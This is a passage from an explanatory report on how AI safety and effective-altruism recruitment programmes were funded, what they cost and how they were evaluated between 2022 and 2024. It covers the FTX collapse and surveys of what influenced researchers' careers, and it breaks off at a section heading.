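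*Midwest EA's Next Steps Retreat Post-Mortem* describes in detail one such weekend in April 2022. About 40 people attended. Half were promising newer members of four university groups, and the rest were organisers from other universities and working professionals. Friday was for getting to know each other, and Saturday was for career planning, with workshops led by an adviser from 80,000 Hours. The organisers cut the Sunday sessions after two people tested positive for COVID-19.

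*Midwest EA's Next Steps Retreat Post-Mortem* reports surveys of the newer members before and after the retreat. The share who put their chance of pursuing a high-impact career at 80% or more rose from 38% (8 of 21) to 43% (3 of 7), which shows almost nothing with so few answers. The average number of people in the movement whom respondents felt comfortable asking for a favour rose more, from 6.4 to 12.5, but only half as many people answered the second survey, and those who had made friends may have been more willing to reply.

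Other retreats were longer or more specialised. Icecone, which Lightcone hosted in Berkeley that winter, focused on risks from AI. Impact Generator, a small series of workshops in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2022, focused on global catastrophic risks. One participant recalls in Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that he expected to stay for three days but stayed for six weeks, because someone he met there offered him a job as a teaching assistant at a machine-learning bootcamp. CEA's survey of newer groups suggested that organisers got more from longer or more narrowly focused events than from CEA's short retreats.

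A weekend retreat could be cheap. *We ran the first West Coast EA Retreat* (AK, Alex and colleagues, 2026) reports spending about $15,000 on 63 people, or roughly $240 each. Levin spent 10 to 12 hours organising the Harvard retreat and about 35 on one in Washington, while the Midwest team probably spent about 80 on theirs. In August 2023 Levin withdrew his endorsement of his essay, partly because retreats were more costly than he had realised. By then he thought retreats should serve a particular audience, such as early-career people who want to meet AI policy staff, and that student groups should concentrate on learning and working together on campus.

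### Bootcamps and research training

People who had finished an introductory course still lacked the skills for technical research. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, and Lightcone Infrastructure set up a three-week bootcamp called MLAB to teach some of those skills. Their announcement, *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, offered about 20 people all-expenses-paid training in modern machine-learning engineering in January 2022, taught by engineers from AI safety organisations. In the end, 28 people took part.

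*Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (Shlegeris and Nadeau, 2022) announced another round for that August, with about 40 places. Redwood would again pay for travel, housing and food, as well as the teaching assistants' salaries. It later ran REMIX, a bootcamp on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a model.

The Center for AI Safety ran the nine-week ML Safety Scholars programme with up to $490,000 from the FTX Future Fund. According to the Center's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, 63 students graduated. If the organisers spent the whole grant, the programme cost about $7,800 per graduate.

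Participants in SERI MATS, SERI's programme for machine-learning alignment theory scholars, did independent research with a mentor, attended talks and workshops, and met other researchers in Berkeley. Full-time Stanford students started the programme, and Open Philanthropy first supported it in November 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists three grants totalling $1,008,127 for the second cohort in April 2022. For a cohort of 30, for example, that would be about $34,000 per scholar.

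Open Philanthropy classified these grants under risks from advanced AI rather than community growth, so Zabel's totals for her team probably exclude them. MATS was nonetheless one of the programmes most directly meant to produce new AI safety researchers.

### What the programmes cost

The Atlas Fellowship was the most expensive programme. It offered high-school students from around the world an 11-day summer programme in California and a $50,000 scholarship. Open Philanthropy gave it $5 million in March 2022 and $1.8 million that December, and Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship* records another $2 million in April 2023. EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* also lists $5 million received from the FTX Future Fund by July 2022, which brings the total to $13.8 million.

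| Programme | Funding or cost | Number | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge course, facilitators only | £22,400 | 168 participants | about £130 |
| West Coast student retreat, 2026 | $15,000 | 63 attendees | about $240 |
| ML Safety Scholars | up to $490,000 | 63 graduates | up to $7,800 |
| University Organizer Fellowship, 2022–2024 | $5.9 million | over 100 places | about $50,000 |
| Atlas Fellowship, 2022–2023 | $13.8 million | not known | $50,000 scholarship plus the summer programme |
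| Century Fellowship, 2022 cohort | $1.9 million | 7 fellows | about $270,000 |

The averages cover very different things. A participant in the Cambridge course had about ten hours with a teacher, while a Century fellow received enough to live on for two years. The money for student organisers paid for groups that might each have had dozens of members.

Stipends for student organisers were among the most controversial uses of the new money, but they were a small part of it. The University Organizer Fellowship's grants for 2022 to 2024 came to about 9% of what Zabel's team had committed in the first ten weeks of 2022. A single round of early-career scholarships in February 2022 cost almost as much as the fellowship's grants over those years, at about $4.8 million according to Longterm Wiki's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*.

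Open Philanthropy gave Atlas $8.8 million in all, one and a half times what it gave through the organiser fellowship. Including the FTX money, Atlas received more than twice the fellowship amount. CEA and the Infrastructure Fund had also paid student organisers, but total spending on stipends would have exceeded Atlas's funding only if those two had contributed more than about $7.9 million. That seems unlikely, since the Infrastructure Fund paid out only $2.4 million for projects of every kind in the first quarter of 2022.

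Atlas was also one of the hardest programmes to evaluate early. A 17-year-old who took part in the summer of 2022 would typically finish a first degree in about 2027, more than three years after the programme closed.

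## November 2022 to 2023: the FTX collapse and the cuts that followed

Open Philanthropy's assets lost almost half their value in 2022 as share prices fell, but this had little effect at first on its spending on recruitment. Berger writes in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy changed its funding bar for global health and wellbeing midway through the year. Charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes, got $350 million instead of the planned $500 million, while longtermist grants, including those for AI safety and community building, grew significantly.

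FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Five members of the Future Fund's team had resigned the day before the filing. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. They did not say how much money was involved.

The best available figure for the promised money that was never paid is about $90 million, which Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire* attributes to one unnamed person familiar with the matter. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reports that the fund said it had awarded $160 million by 1 September, including any grants it had not yet paid. Together, the two figures suggest that over half of the promised money never arrived. This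 is a rough guess, because the fund may have made more grants that autumn, and the total may include offers that recipients turned down, such as $7.5 million for the research website Our World in Data. Neither report specifies how much of the unpaid money was for AI safety or recruitment.

Some grantees had already made plans that depended on FTX funding. Korbinian Kettnaker had to leave a doctoral programme at Cambridge when the funding fell through, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding* (2023), a summary of a Reuters report.

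### The pause at Open Philanthropy

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community growth. It had no money in FTX, but it expected many of the Future Fund's grantees to come to it instead. It also had less to give, partly because Meta's shares had fallen, and the number of longtermist projects was still growing. It would therefore have to turn down a larger share of applicants.

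The pause lasted roughly a month, during which Open Philanthropy honoured its existing commitments and paid for whatever its main grantees needed to avoid costly disruption. It also made some urgent grants, especially small ones that seemed sure to clear a higher bar. It kept accepting applications to its open calls but put off evaluating most of them.

Readers disagreed about what a funder should do when another collapses. One urged Open Philanthropy to spend considerably more for a year or so. Another replied that many of the projects that had lost funding might never find a new donor, and that three months of pay would help people move on without prolonging weak projects. A third suggested asking the former Future Fund team which of its grants it had been most enthusiastic about, since it had already assessed them.

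In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* (2022), Open Philanthropy invited applications from FTX grantees whose grants had not arrived and from those who had been paid but wanted to set the money aside to return it. It said it would judge them by the same rising standard as everyone else, with some allowance for the value of stability, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. It later reported giving $753,162 to help individual FTX grantees with career transitions. This figure excludes its grants to organisations, which it listed separately.

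### How Open Philanthropy set the new bar

In January 2023, Holden Karnofsky explained how Open Philanthropy had decided what it would fund in the future. Staff had ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-linked funders. They placed one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. Team leaders ranked their own teams' grants, using rough estimates of impact and a good deal of intuition, and Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team leaders. Staff sometimes split a grant into parts, since the first million dollars might do much more good than the second.

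They then worked out how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if it wanted its longtermist money to last 20 to 50 years. The standard formula for this is:

Yearly spending = capital × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly return after inflation and n is the number of years. At a 5% return, spending about 8% of the initial capital each year would exhaust it in 20 years, and spending 5.5% would exhaust it in 50. For a hypothetical endowment of $4 billion, that is about $320 million or $220 million a year.

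Finally, they divided the ranked grants into tiers and looked at what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier. They decided to fund tier 4 and above, plus tier 5 under certain conditions, for example if a grant took little time to investigate.

About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted over the 18 months would have qualified for tier 4 or better, and about 70% for tier 5 or better. Karnofsky thought it reasonable to estimate that 55% would still get funding, leaving 45% below the new bar. One reader counted 142 longtermist grants in the period, worth about $235 million. By that count, roughly $106 million of the grants would have missed the bar, with a range of $70 million to $141 million.

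The share of projects below the bar could be quite different, because the ten largest grants made up more than half of the total, and one of them, to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made up about a sixth. Two of the ten were for community building: $8.9 million for a coworking space in Harvard Square and $7.1 million for EA Funds to pass on to others. Karnofsky gave no breakdown by field, so outsiders cannot tell whether community building did better or worse than research. Some readers asked him to publish the tiers, but others objected that people would treat them as grades for whole organisations, although staff had put the list together quickly and for another purpose.

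Karnofsky stressed that the 45% were not necessarily bad grants. The bar had risen because there was less money from other funders and more competition for it. The exercise forced staff to judge which grants were worth most, a question Zabel's team had been spending less time on. When a reader asked how much more good a borderline grant now had to do, Karnofsky had no good answer. He said Open Philanthropy had ranked longtermist grants largely because it was hard to put numbers on them. A ranking can help a funder choose between a student group and a research project, but it can't show how much more one achieves than the other.

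Open Philanthropy could have afforded a lower funding bar for a while. According to Karnofsky, its longtermist spending could roughly double before it was on course to use up the capital within 20 years. That implies it was spending about 4% of the capital a year, and with a 5% return the money would never run out at that rate. It was leaving room to increase spending because it expected good opportunities to grow faster than its capital over the next few years.

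Some readers thought this was far too cautious if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. Karnofsky replied that money might be especially useful shortly before then, when it would be clearer what to do, and that even a 10 to 25% chance of a longer wait was some reason to save. He added that the grants just below the bar could justify faster spending if they were strong enough, but after looking through the ranking, he didn't think they were. This is the nearest he came to judging the grants that missed out negatively, and it applied to research as well as recruitment.

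### Demands for repayment

Grantees who had received their money worried about losing it, because bankruptcy administrators can sometimes recover payments that a company made before it failed, a process known as a clawback. Bloomberg News reported that millions of dollars in grants had come from an FTX subsidiary that was now bankrupt too. 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit working on pandemic preparedness, had already spent $25,000 that came from one such company. It was holding a later grant of $350,000 and had no immediate plans to spend it.

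A reader suggested that Open Philanthropy could insure grantees against clawbacks, which might cost little and spare many people worry. Staff replied that they did not expect to offer this. Another reader pointed out that insurance could make lawsuits more likely, since it is more tempting to sue someone who can pay.

The largest repayment that affected community building came from Effective Ventures, the two charities that housed CEA and 80,000 Hours. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* reports that the charities settled with the FTX estate for $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. They paid with money that had come from FTX or that other donors had knowingly allowed them to use. If CEA had already spent part of its roughly $14 million from the Future Fund on conferences and student groups, other donors covered that cost.

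### The shortage at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, the part of EA Funds that mainly supports work on risks from AI and biotechnology, ran short of money in 2023. It had paid out $12 million in 2022, and Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of its funding. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which had paid out $13 million, got 84% of its funding from Open Philanthropy.

That summer Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants to the two funds with a temporary matching offer. For six months it would add $2 to every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million for each fund. EA Funds estimated that this would leave both with large gaps:

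| Per month | Long-Term Future Fund | EA Infrastructure Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Grants worth making | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| Expected donations | $120,000 | $67,000 |
| Donations plus matching | $360,000 | $200,000 |
| Shortfall | $640,000 | $600,000 |

EA Funds attributed the past year's fall in donations partly to weak technology shares and cryptocurrencies, and partly to FTX, whose collapse had left other longtermist organisations looking for money too. Open Philanthropy changed its support because, after the Future Fund closed, it and EA Funds both wanted small projects to have a more independent place to apply. Some people had been working for both organisations, including Asya Bergal, who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund and was now due to step down. Zabel wrote that the matching money was not necessarily a strong endorsement of the funds, though she thought they had supported many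 valuable projects that her team hadn't come across.

The shortage affected people whom the earlier spending had trained. EA Funds quoted Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund who also runs Lightcone, as saying that many participants in MATS, a research training programme, had applied for funding to continue research they began there. Habryka considered these applications urgent and better than usual, but thought many of the fund's pending opportunities would probably go unfunded. Money spent on training researchers achieves much less if nobody can fund their first year of work.

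The emergency ended fairly quickly. By mid-September the Long-Term Future Fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching, and was no longer badly short of money for the next six months. By 21 December it had received at least $1.75 million in donations, enough to use its whole match. The Infrastructure Fund had used only $1.3 million of its match, which implies about $650,000 in donations. Individual donors were thus much less willing to rescue the fund that specialised in meta work, though that fund had also expected fewer donations.

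Lack of money doesn't explain every closure that year. Someone who had decided to shut down AI Safety Support said that a bad experience applying to EA Funds was a significant part of the decision.

### What continued

Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants across all its fields in 2022, up from roughly $400 million the year before, and expected to exceed $700 million in 2023. Karnofsky expected longtermist funding to stay level or rise in the coming years despite the higher bar for grants, because so many good projects had lost their other funder. He also expected to end support for more projects than usual, but to give them enough notice to plan.

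Open Philanthropy continued to pay student group organisers and did not change its approach to these groups until 2024, though applicants to the University Organizer Fellowship may have waited longer during the pause. Berger also listed 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact's courses and translations of writing about effective altruism among the community-growth grants in his review of 2022. The collapse removed one of the two large funders and made the other more selective, but the recruitment effort continued.

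### Damage to the movement's reputation

The scandal also made effective altruism less attractive to join. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune finances Open Philanthropy, wrote publicly that the movement had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behaviour or given him a convenient excuse for it. Stanford University removed its announcement of a $1.5 million Future Fund grant for pandemic research, according to Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development*.

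It is hard to say how much this reduced recruitment. In surveys after the collapse, members' satisfaction with the movement had fallen by half a point to a point, to about 7.5 out of 10, and 30% said they had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leaders. Ben West, by then CEA's interim managing director, concluded that attitudes overall had not changed very much. AnonymousEAForumAccount (2023) disagreed in *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?*, which collected public data on activity such as donations, web traffic, events and courses, and found a broad decline.

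The activity data seem more relevant to recruitment than a survey of group members, which misses people who never join. But smaller budgets could have caused some of the decline. The data also cover effective altruism as a whole, and interest in AI safety may have grown while interest in the movement fell, because ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy.

Concerns about reputation also affected how the organisations worked together. Open Philanthropy wanted fewer ties with EA Funds, partly so that neither could embarrass the other. Effective Ventures decided to spin off CEA, 80,000 Hours and its other projects as independent organisations because the FTX scandal had made the drawbacks of housing them together much clearer.

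### Closures in which results played a part

The AI Safety Field Building Hub began in the summer of 2022 with money from the Future Fund and closed when that money ran out about six months later. It tried to interest established machine-learning researchers in AI safety. Its founder had already interviewed 97 of them, and the Hub published most of the transcripts, an analysis of the answers and an interactive guide to common objections.

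AI Safety Field Building Hub also ran a pilot survey in which researchers spent about five hours reading and answering questions about AI safety. Of the 28 who finished, eight seemed interested afterwards, including two who seemed highly interested, and two others seemed actively annoyed. The Hub called this ratio "not great" and wanted better numbers before going further. The earlier interviews had looked more promising. About five months after them, 12 of the 82 researchers who answered a follow-up said the conversation had led them to do something new in their work. But those interviews took place before the Hub existed, so they don't show what its FTX grant achieved.

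The Hub also missed two of its main aims, which were to take on projects suggested by the community and to mentor newcomers to field-building. The founder found few outside suggestions more appealing than the existing plans and disliked hiring and training people. The Hub never carried out an impact assessment. The founder said that the surveys would probably have expanded if the pilot had gone better and the funding had lasted. The plan was to seek new funding for a smaller organisation with a narrower focus.

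The Atlas Fellowship lasted a year longer, and its closure is harder to blame on FTX. Atlas planned for about 100 students in its first summer (Atlas Fellowship, 2022), and 111 from 18 countries attended. If all of them received the full $50,000 scholarship, the scholarships alone cost about $5.6 million. Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000 for 2023, so scholarships for 100 fellows would cost $1 million. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in April 2023, after the higher bar took effect, so it presumably still thought the programme was worth funding at that size.

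Atlas nevertheless announced in November 2023 that it would run no more programmes. Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023) gives funding as one reason. Atlas co-founder Jonas Vollmer had hoped to reach hundreds of students a year and no longer expected funders to pay for that. Vollmer wrote that the programme had helped exceptional young people take on ambitious projects, but less than he had hoped. He mentioned a thorough impact evaluation but gave no results, so it is unclear how far Atlas fell short or whether a smaller, cheaper version would have been worth keeping.

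Doubts about value were also part of why Lightcone closed its shared offices in Berkeley that year. Another reason Atlas stopped was that AI was advancing quickly, and several of its staff thought they would do more good by working on AI safety themselves than by running programmes for teenagers.

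## Surveys of 2020 and 2023: what researchers said had influenced them

When Zabel decided in 2022 to spend faster and evaluate less, she relied partly on a survey her team at Open Philanthropy had run in the autumn of 2020. The team ran a second one in 2023, after FTX collapsed. Both times, it asked people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had led them towards that work. Many credited programmes that Open Philanthropy funded. But much of what they described happened before the surge, and it is hard to tell how many careers the programmes changed.

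### Who answered in 2020

Zabel and her colleague Eli Rose invited 242 people, and 217 answered. That is a very high response rate for a questionnaire that probably took around three hours, though Open Philanthropy offered $200 to each respondent or to a charity of their choice.

Most of the names came from advisers in fields such as technical AI safety, biosecurity and community building. Rose asked them for people whose careers looked especially valuable, and whom they had first noticed or come to think more highly of since mid-2017. As a guide, an adviser should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent the person from being permanently barred from the field. Some of the advisers worked for organisations that the survey asked about.

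Rose reports that 61% of the resulting group had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and 39% had a doctorate or were working on one.

Rose also weighted each respondent by the expected value of their career, so that two people with a weight of 10 counted as much as one with a weight of 20. Advisers supplied the weights, which Rose stressed were guesses. A few people got far larger weights than the rest. People who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights, so their influences count for more in the weighted results.

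### Open and prompted questions

Open Philanthropy asked respondents in two ways what had helped them. It began with an open question, which asked them to think back to their teenage years and list whatever had raised their expected positive impact above that of similar people, such as siblings or classmates. They then picked the four most important items. This produced 867 answers, including books, conversations, medical school and supportive families. A little under half were clearly connected to effective altruism or neighbouring communities.

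Later, respondents saw a list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places from those communities. They rated how much each had helped or hindered them, and named the three that had helped most. Rose converted the ratings into points: 1 for slight help, 3 for help and 10 for a lot of help, with the same numbers below zero for hindrance. An influence's share of the credit was then:

Share = sum of (respondent's weight × points for this influence) ÷ sum of (respondent's weight × points for all influences)

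The shares show only how the influences compare with one another, so they would be the same if every influence had helped half as much.

The open and prompted questions gave noticeably different results. Local groups, which included student groups, came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours on the open questions, but fourth or seventh on the prompted ones, which gave respondents a list. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second on the prompted questions and 13th or 15th on the open ones. It could see who gave each answer, and some respondents may have been crediting it for the other organisations it funded. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's ranking.

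Rose was more suspicious of the prompted answers in general, because someone asked whether an organisation helped them may really be answering whether they like it. A list can also remind people of things they had forgotten, though. When Rose looked closely at 50 respondents, about a fifth had been inconsistent, putting one organisation, text or meeting place among the four most important things in their lives and later ranking a different one above it.

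### Who got the credit in 2020

Among the 34 items, organisations got 60 to 70% of the credit, writings 20 to 30%, and groups and discussion platforms 10 to 20%. Rose lists groups among the influences that did well on every measure he used, along with 80,000 Hours, CEA, the Future of Humanity Institute and the works of Nick Bostrom, Peter Singer and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. No item got more than 10% of the points.

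Student groups received most of the credit given to groups. Rose put their share at 64%, or 76% when he weighted respondents by the value of their careers. That means student groups received less than about 8% of all the points.

Credit was also concentrated in a few groups. Respondents mentioned 66 groups, but those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of the points, or 53% with weighting. This makes it harder to use the survey to justify the University Organizer Fellowship, which paid people in more than 100 places. The four leading groups were older than many others, so newer ones might have caught up in time, but the survey could not show whether they would.

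In the discussion *CEA should publish what it has learned about group support work and invest in structured evaluation*, a defender of CEA cited the survey as strong enough evidence that supporting groups was worthwhile. A critic accepted that groups were valuable, at least for longtermism, but pointed out that the survey gave very little information about why some did better than others. The reason could be the university's prestige, the group's age or a paid organiser, and a funder can easily pay for only the organiser.

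A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Some said that running the group drew them into the field, which is a real effect. But a student who starts an effective altruism group is presumably interested already, and might well have found another way in.

The highest-scoring influences got about 40 times as many points as the lowest. Before the survey, Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts mattered more than 100 times as much as others, so they concluded that impact was spread more evenly than they had expected. But they did not adjust the results for size or cost. An organisation with 40 times the points and 100 times the budget would be a worse investment, so these results are little help in deciding where additional funding should go.

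The survey results also gave some support to programmes for teenagers. Respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20 on average, and thought 16 would have been best. Only five wished they had heard later. Rose recognised that committed people may remember their younger selves as more sympathetic to the ideas than they were, but he still became more optimistic about high-school outreach. The survey also left out anyone who had encountered the ideas at 16 and disliked them. Open Philanthropy began funding the Atlas Fellowship about 16 months after the survey ended.

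Groups also did well in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which was much larger and not by invitation. In that survey, 25.6% of respondents chose groups as one of the largest influences on their ability to do good, compared with 38.7% for personal contacts and 37.1% for the 80,000 Hours website. So the importance of groups does not seem to result from whom Open Philanthropy's advisers happened to know. But the second survey shares the first one's main weakness, because its respondents were also people who had stayed involved.

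### The 2023 results

The second survey had 329 respondents, including employees of AI companies, staff at safety and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Asya Bergal published some of the results in March 2026 in an argument for more work of this kind. About 197 respondents (60%) credited a programme her team was funding when they answered the open question about their four main influences.

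| Influence | Respondents naming it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MLAB or REMIX | 7 | 2% |
| Global Challenges Project | 7 | 2% |
| SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship | 6 | 2% |
| AI Safety Fundamentals course (online) | 5 | 2% |

The last five are programmes that started or grew during the surge. Together they received 31 mentions, so at most 31 people (9% of the sample) named any of them, fewer than named Yudkowsky's writing.

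### Why the newer programmes got so few mentions

The new programmes may have had little effect. Hardly anyone thought they were decisive, even though they offered far more per person than an ordinary student group, with expert teachers, free travel or a large scholarship.

It may also have been too early to tell in 2023. Rose had noticed in the first survey that two to four years often passed between someone hearing of effective altruism and becoming known to his advisers. At that pace, a student who first met these ideas on a course in the summer of 2022 would typically have come to their attention between 2024 and 2026, and Atlas's teenagers would take longer.

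The programmes were also small. The two MLAB bootcamps had room for about 70 people in total, so if all seven people who named MLAB or REMIX had attended one of them, about a tenth of the participants would have named the programmes. Some may have attended only REMIX, which would lower the rate. Bootcamps of this size could not have received 82 mentions. Student groups, by contrast, had been running for years at dozens of universities.

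Chance also affects counts this low. If the 329 had been a random sample, six mentions would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.7% to 4%. The difference between seven mentions for MLAB and REMIX and five for the online course is too small to show that MLAB and REMIX did better.

The people who named a programme as an influence may not all have been its students, since teachers could have named it too. Aric Floyd, for example, who now presents videos for 80,000 Hours, taught at the Atlas Fellowship, where he met the colleague who later brought him into that job.

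Timing and size seem enough to explain the low numbers, so the survey is only weak evidence either way about whether the new programmes worked.

The larger numbers have the opposite problem, because some of them reflect older and cheaper work. Separating that work from the effects of the surge would require knowing how many of the 329 had entered the field before 2021, which Bergal does not report. She says the answers mainly reflect what happened from 2020 to 2022. If the effects were spread evenly over those three years, about a third came before 2021.

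The true proportion could be higher. The 2020 survey was meant to capture recent influences, but most of the effects it recorded dated from 2015 to 2018, and the average respondent had first heard of effective altruism in 2015. Someone who worked on the EA Survey told Rose this was to be expected because only about 20% of employees at effective altruism organisations in their sample had joined the movement after 2017. If the 2023 survey had the same delay, it would mostly have recorded effects from 2018 to 2021.

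Many of the 82 people who credited a university group had therefore probably attended one before paid organisers became common. In the 2020–2021 school year, only six of CEA's 17 focus universities had funding for an organiser. Dividing the much larger 2021 budget by the number of careers in the survey would compare new spending with results from earlier years. The survey cannot show whether the larger budgets produced more careers or just made the same kind of group more expensive.

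### From influence to cause

80,000 Hours cites the 2023 survey to support its view that AI safety would not have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruitment. That view is plausible, but the influences people named in the survey may not be what caused them to enter the field.

The 25% is the share of people in the field who credited a group, but a funder needs to know the share of group members who entered the field. Bergal doesn't say how many students the groups reached. The 82 successes would be about 4% of 2,000 students, but about 0.4% of 20,000.

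The real number of successes must be higher than 82, because the survey did not include everyone in the field. If it reached a third of the people who would have credited a group, there were about 246 successes, which is 12% of students if there were 2,000 of them and 1.2% if there were 20,000. Only following everyone who took part, as some programmes later tried to do, can remove this tenfold uncertainty about the number of students.

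The groups' estimated effect could be positive or negative, depending on how many members they had. Suppose that the 82 were the only members who entered the field, and that 1% of such students would have entered without a group. With 2,000 members, 20 would have entered anyway, so the groups added 62 people. With 20,000, 200 would have entered anyway, so the groups drove away 118. The second case is unlikely, but the table of influences would be the same in both.

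Few respondents reported being harmed. In the 2020 survey, hindrance accounted for less than 10% of the points for all but a few of the 34 influences. This is only slightly reassuring, because people who disliked a group enough to leave the field weren't in the sample.

The way Open Philanthropy found its respondents may also have raised the 60% figure. Bergal says the process was ad hoc and that some names came from organisations doing capacity building. If, for example, 100 of the 329 respondents came from such organisations and 90 of those credited a funded programme, the figure for everyone else would be 107 out of 229, or 47%, which is still high but not a majority.

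Respondents also knew who was asking, which Bergal acknowledges may have primed them to think of programmes her employer funded. She says her team tries to correct for some of these biases when it uses the data. Open Philanthropy's rise from 13th or 15th place to first or second in 2020 shows that the wording of a question can matter a great deal. The effect was probably smaller for the 60% figure, which comes from an open question. But Rose suspected that knowing the purpose of the 2020 survey had influenced respondents' answers to its open questions too.

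The most direct way to find out about causes was to ask what would have happened otherwise. The 2020 questionnaire asked whether another event would have had a similar effect, but none of the four measures Rose used to compare influences took the answers into account. People may not know the answer anyway, since a student who joined a reading group in the first year of university cannot observe how their life would have gone without it.

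The surveys are still a good reason to think that student groups changed people's careers, but they don't give a good estimate of the size of the effect. Respondents could name any influence, including parents and teachers, and a quarter named a student group, so it would be surprising if the groups had changed very few careers.

### Several programmes, one career

Bergal could not publish individual respondents' answers, so she asked some people in the field to describe how they had come to work in it. She had the AI model Claude summarise most of their stories. She says she cherry-picked the stories to some extent, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate, but they show that many programmes can contribute to one person's career.

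Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, received a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk, when he started at Harvard. He joined a group of seven to ten students who met weekly in a dining hall, and went to a long workshop in California. He then attended REMIX, applied for an internship at Redwood Research and became director of the Harvard AI Safety Team. Wu thinks the students' repeated reminders to apply for things made a large difference and made him much more likely to attend REMIX.

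Wu also valued the chance to visit Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley whose community he met through REMIX. If the group, the bootcamp and Constellation were all essential, the funders of each could truthfully say that Wu would not be at OpenAI without their funding. Adding up their claims would count one career three times. Giving each funder a third of the credit would correct the total, but it would understate the loss if any one of them had withdrawn.

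Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, has an even longer list of influences. He helped run the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland while doing a doctorate in physics, took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, joined the MATS pilot, and travelled from Australia to the Icecone workshop in Berkeley. He then sent one of MATS's organisers a document on how to improve the programme and was invited to join the team.

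When Kidd ranked his influences for Bergal, the first four were his university group, *The Precipice*, Icecone and a work of fiction by Yudkowsky. The MATS reading group came fifth and its research phase seventh, behind an unsuccessful application to the Center on Long-Term Risk. A survey that asked him for his top four would therefore have missed MATS, the programme he says launched his career and that he now runs. Limiting people to four answers can hide the value of programmes that come late in a career, though counting every participant as a success can exaggerate it.

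The size of the effect also varies from person to person. Catherine Brewer, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, guesses that knowing people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety brought forward the decision to take it seriously by perhaps six months, though this then led to a summer fellowship. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a full-time job at a trading firm. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded Nanda to be less of a perfectionist about AI safety careers and led to introductions to people in the field, some of whom Nanda already knew. Each case would count as one mention in the 2023 table, although the first may have added half a year of work and the second an entire career.

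## First estimates of cost per researcher, 2023 to 2024

The 2020 and 2023 surveys included only people who had entered the field or seemed likely to, so they could not show what it cost to bring someone in. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, NunoSempere (2021) had tried to find out whether the impact of such organisations could be quantified, but did not produce a numerical estimate for any of them because too much about each was still uncertain.

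Estimates were published in July 2023, from a model built for the Center for AI Safety, and in January 2024, from a study of a programme called AI Safety Camp. The model covers several programmes that the surge paid for, but most of its inputs are guesses. The study followed real careers, but AI Safety Camp was not part of the surge.

### Counting research in quality-adjusted years

A simple count of researchers treats an engineer in a first job and a famous professor as equal. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which presents the Center's model, uses quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) instead. One QARY is a year of work by an average research scientist on a reference safety topic. The reference topic is adversarial robustness, which means making AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them. The model scales all other work up or down from there:

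| Factor | What counts as 1 | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 40 hours a week for 50 weeks | Less for part-time research |
| Role | Research scientist | Professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | Average for machine-learning researchers | Student programmes about 0.9 to 1.5 |
| Relevance | Adversarial robustness | Trojans (hidden behaviour planted in a model) 10 |
| Productivity | The peak of a career | Less for beginners |
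| Timing | Work done today | 20% less for each year of delay |
| Staying in AI | Certain to stay | Less as the chance of leaving grows |

To value a participant, the model multiplies these factors at each moment and adds up the results over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × role × ability × relevance × productivity × timing × chance of staying in AI) dt

The benefit of a programme is what its participants would produce with it minus what they would produce without it. The same subtraction gives the number of added researchers, but the benefit in the model can also include the effect of changing the topic a future scientist works on.

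Some of the weights are open to dispute. One professor counts as much as 100 engineers, so a programme whose alumni mostly write code for safety teams will score poorly. Policy work gets no weight because the model covers only technical research.

### A simple case, and what the discount does to it

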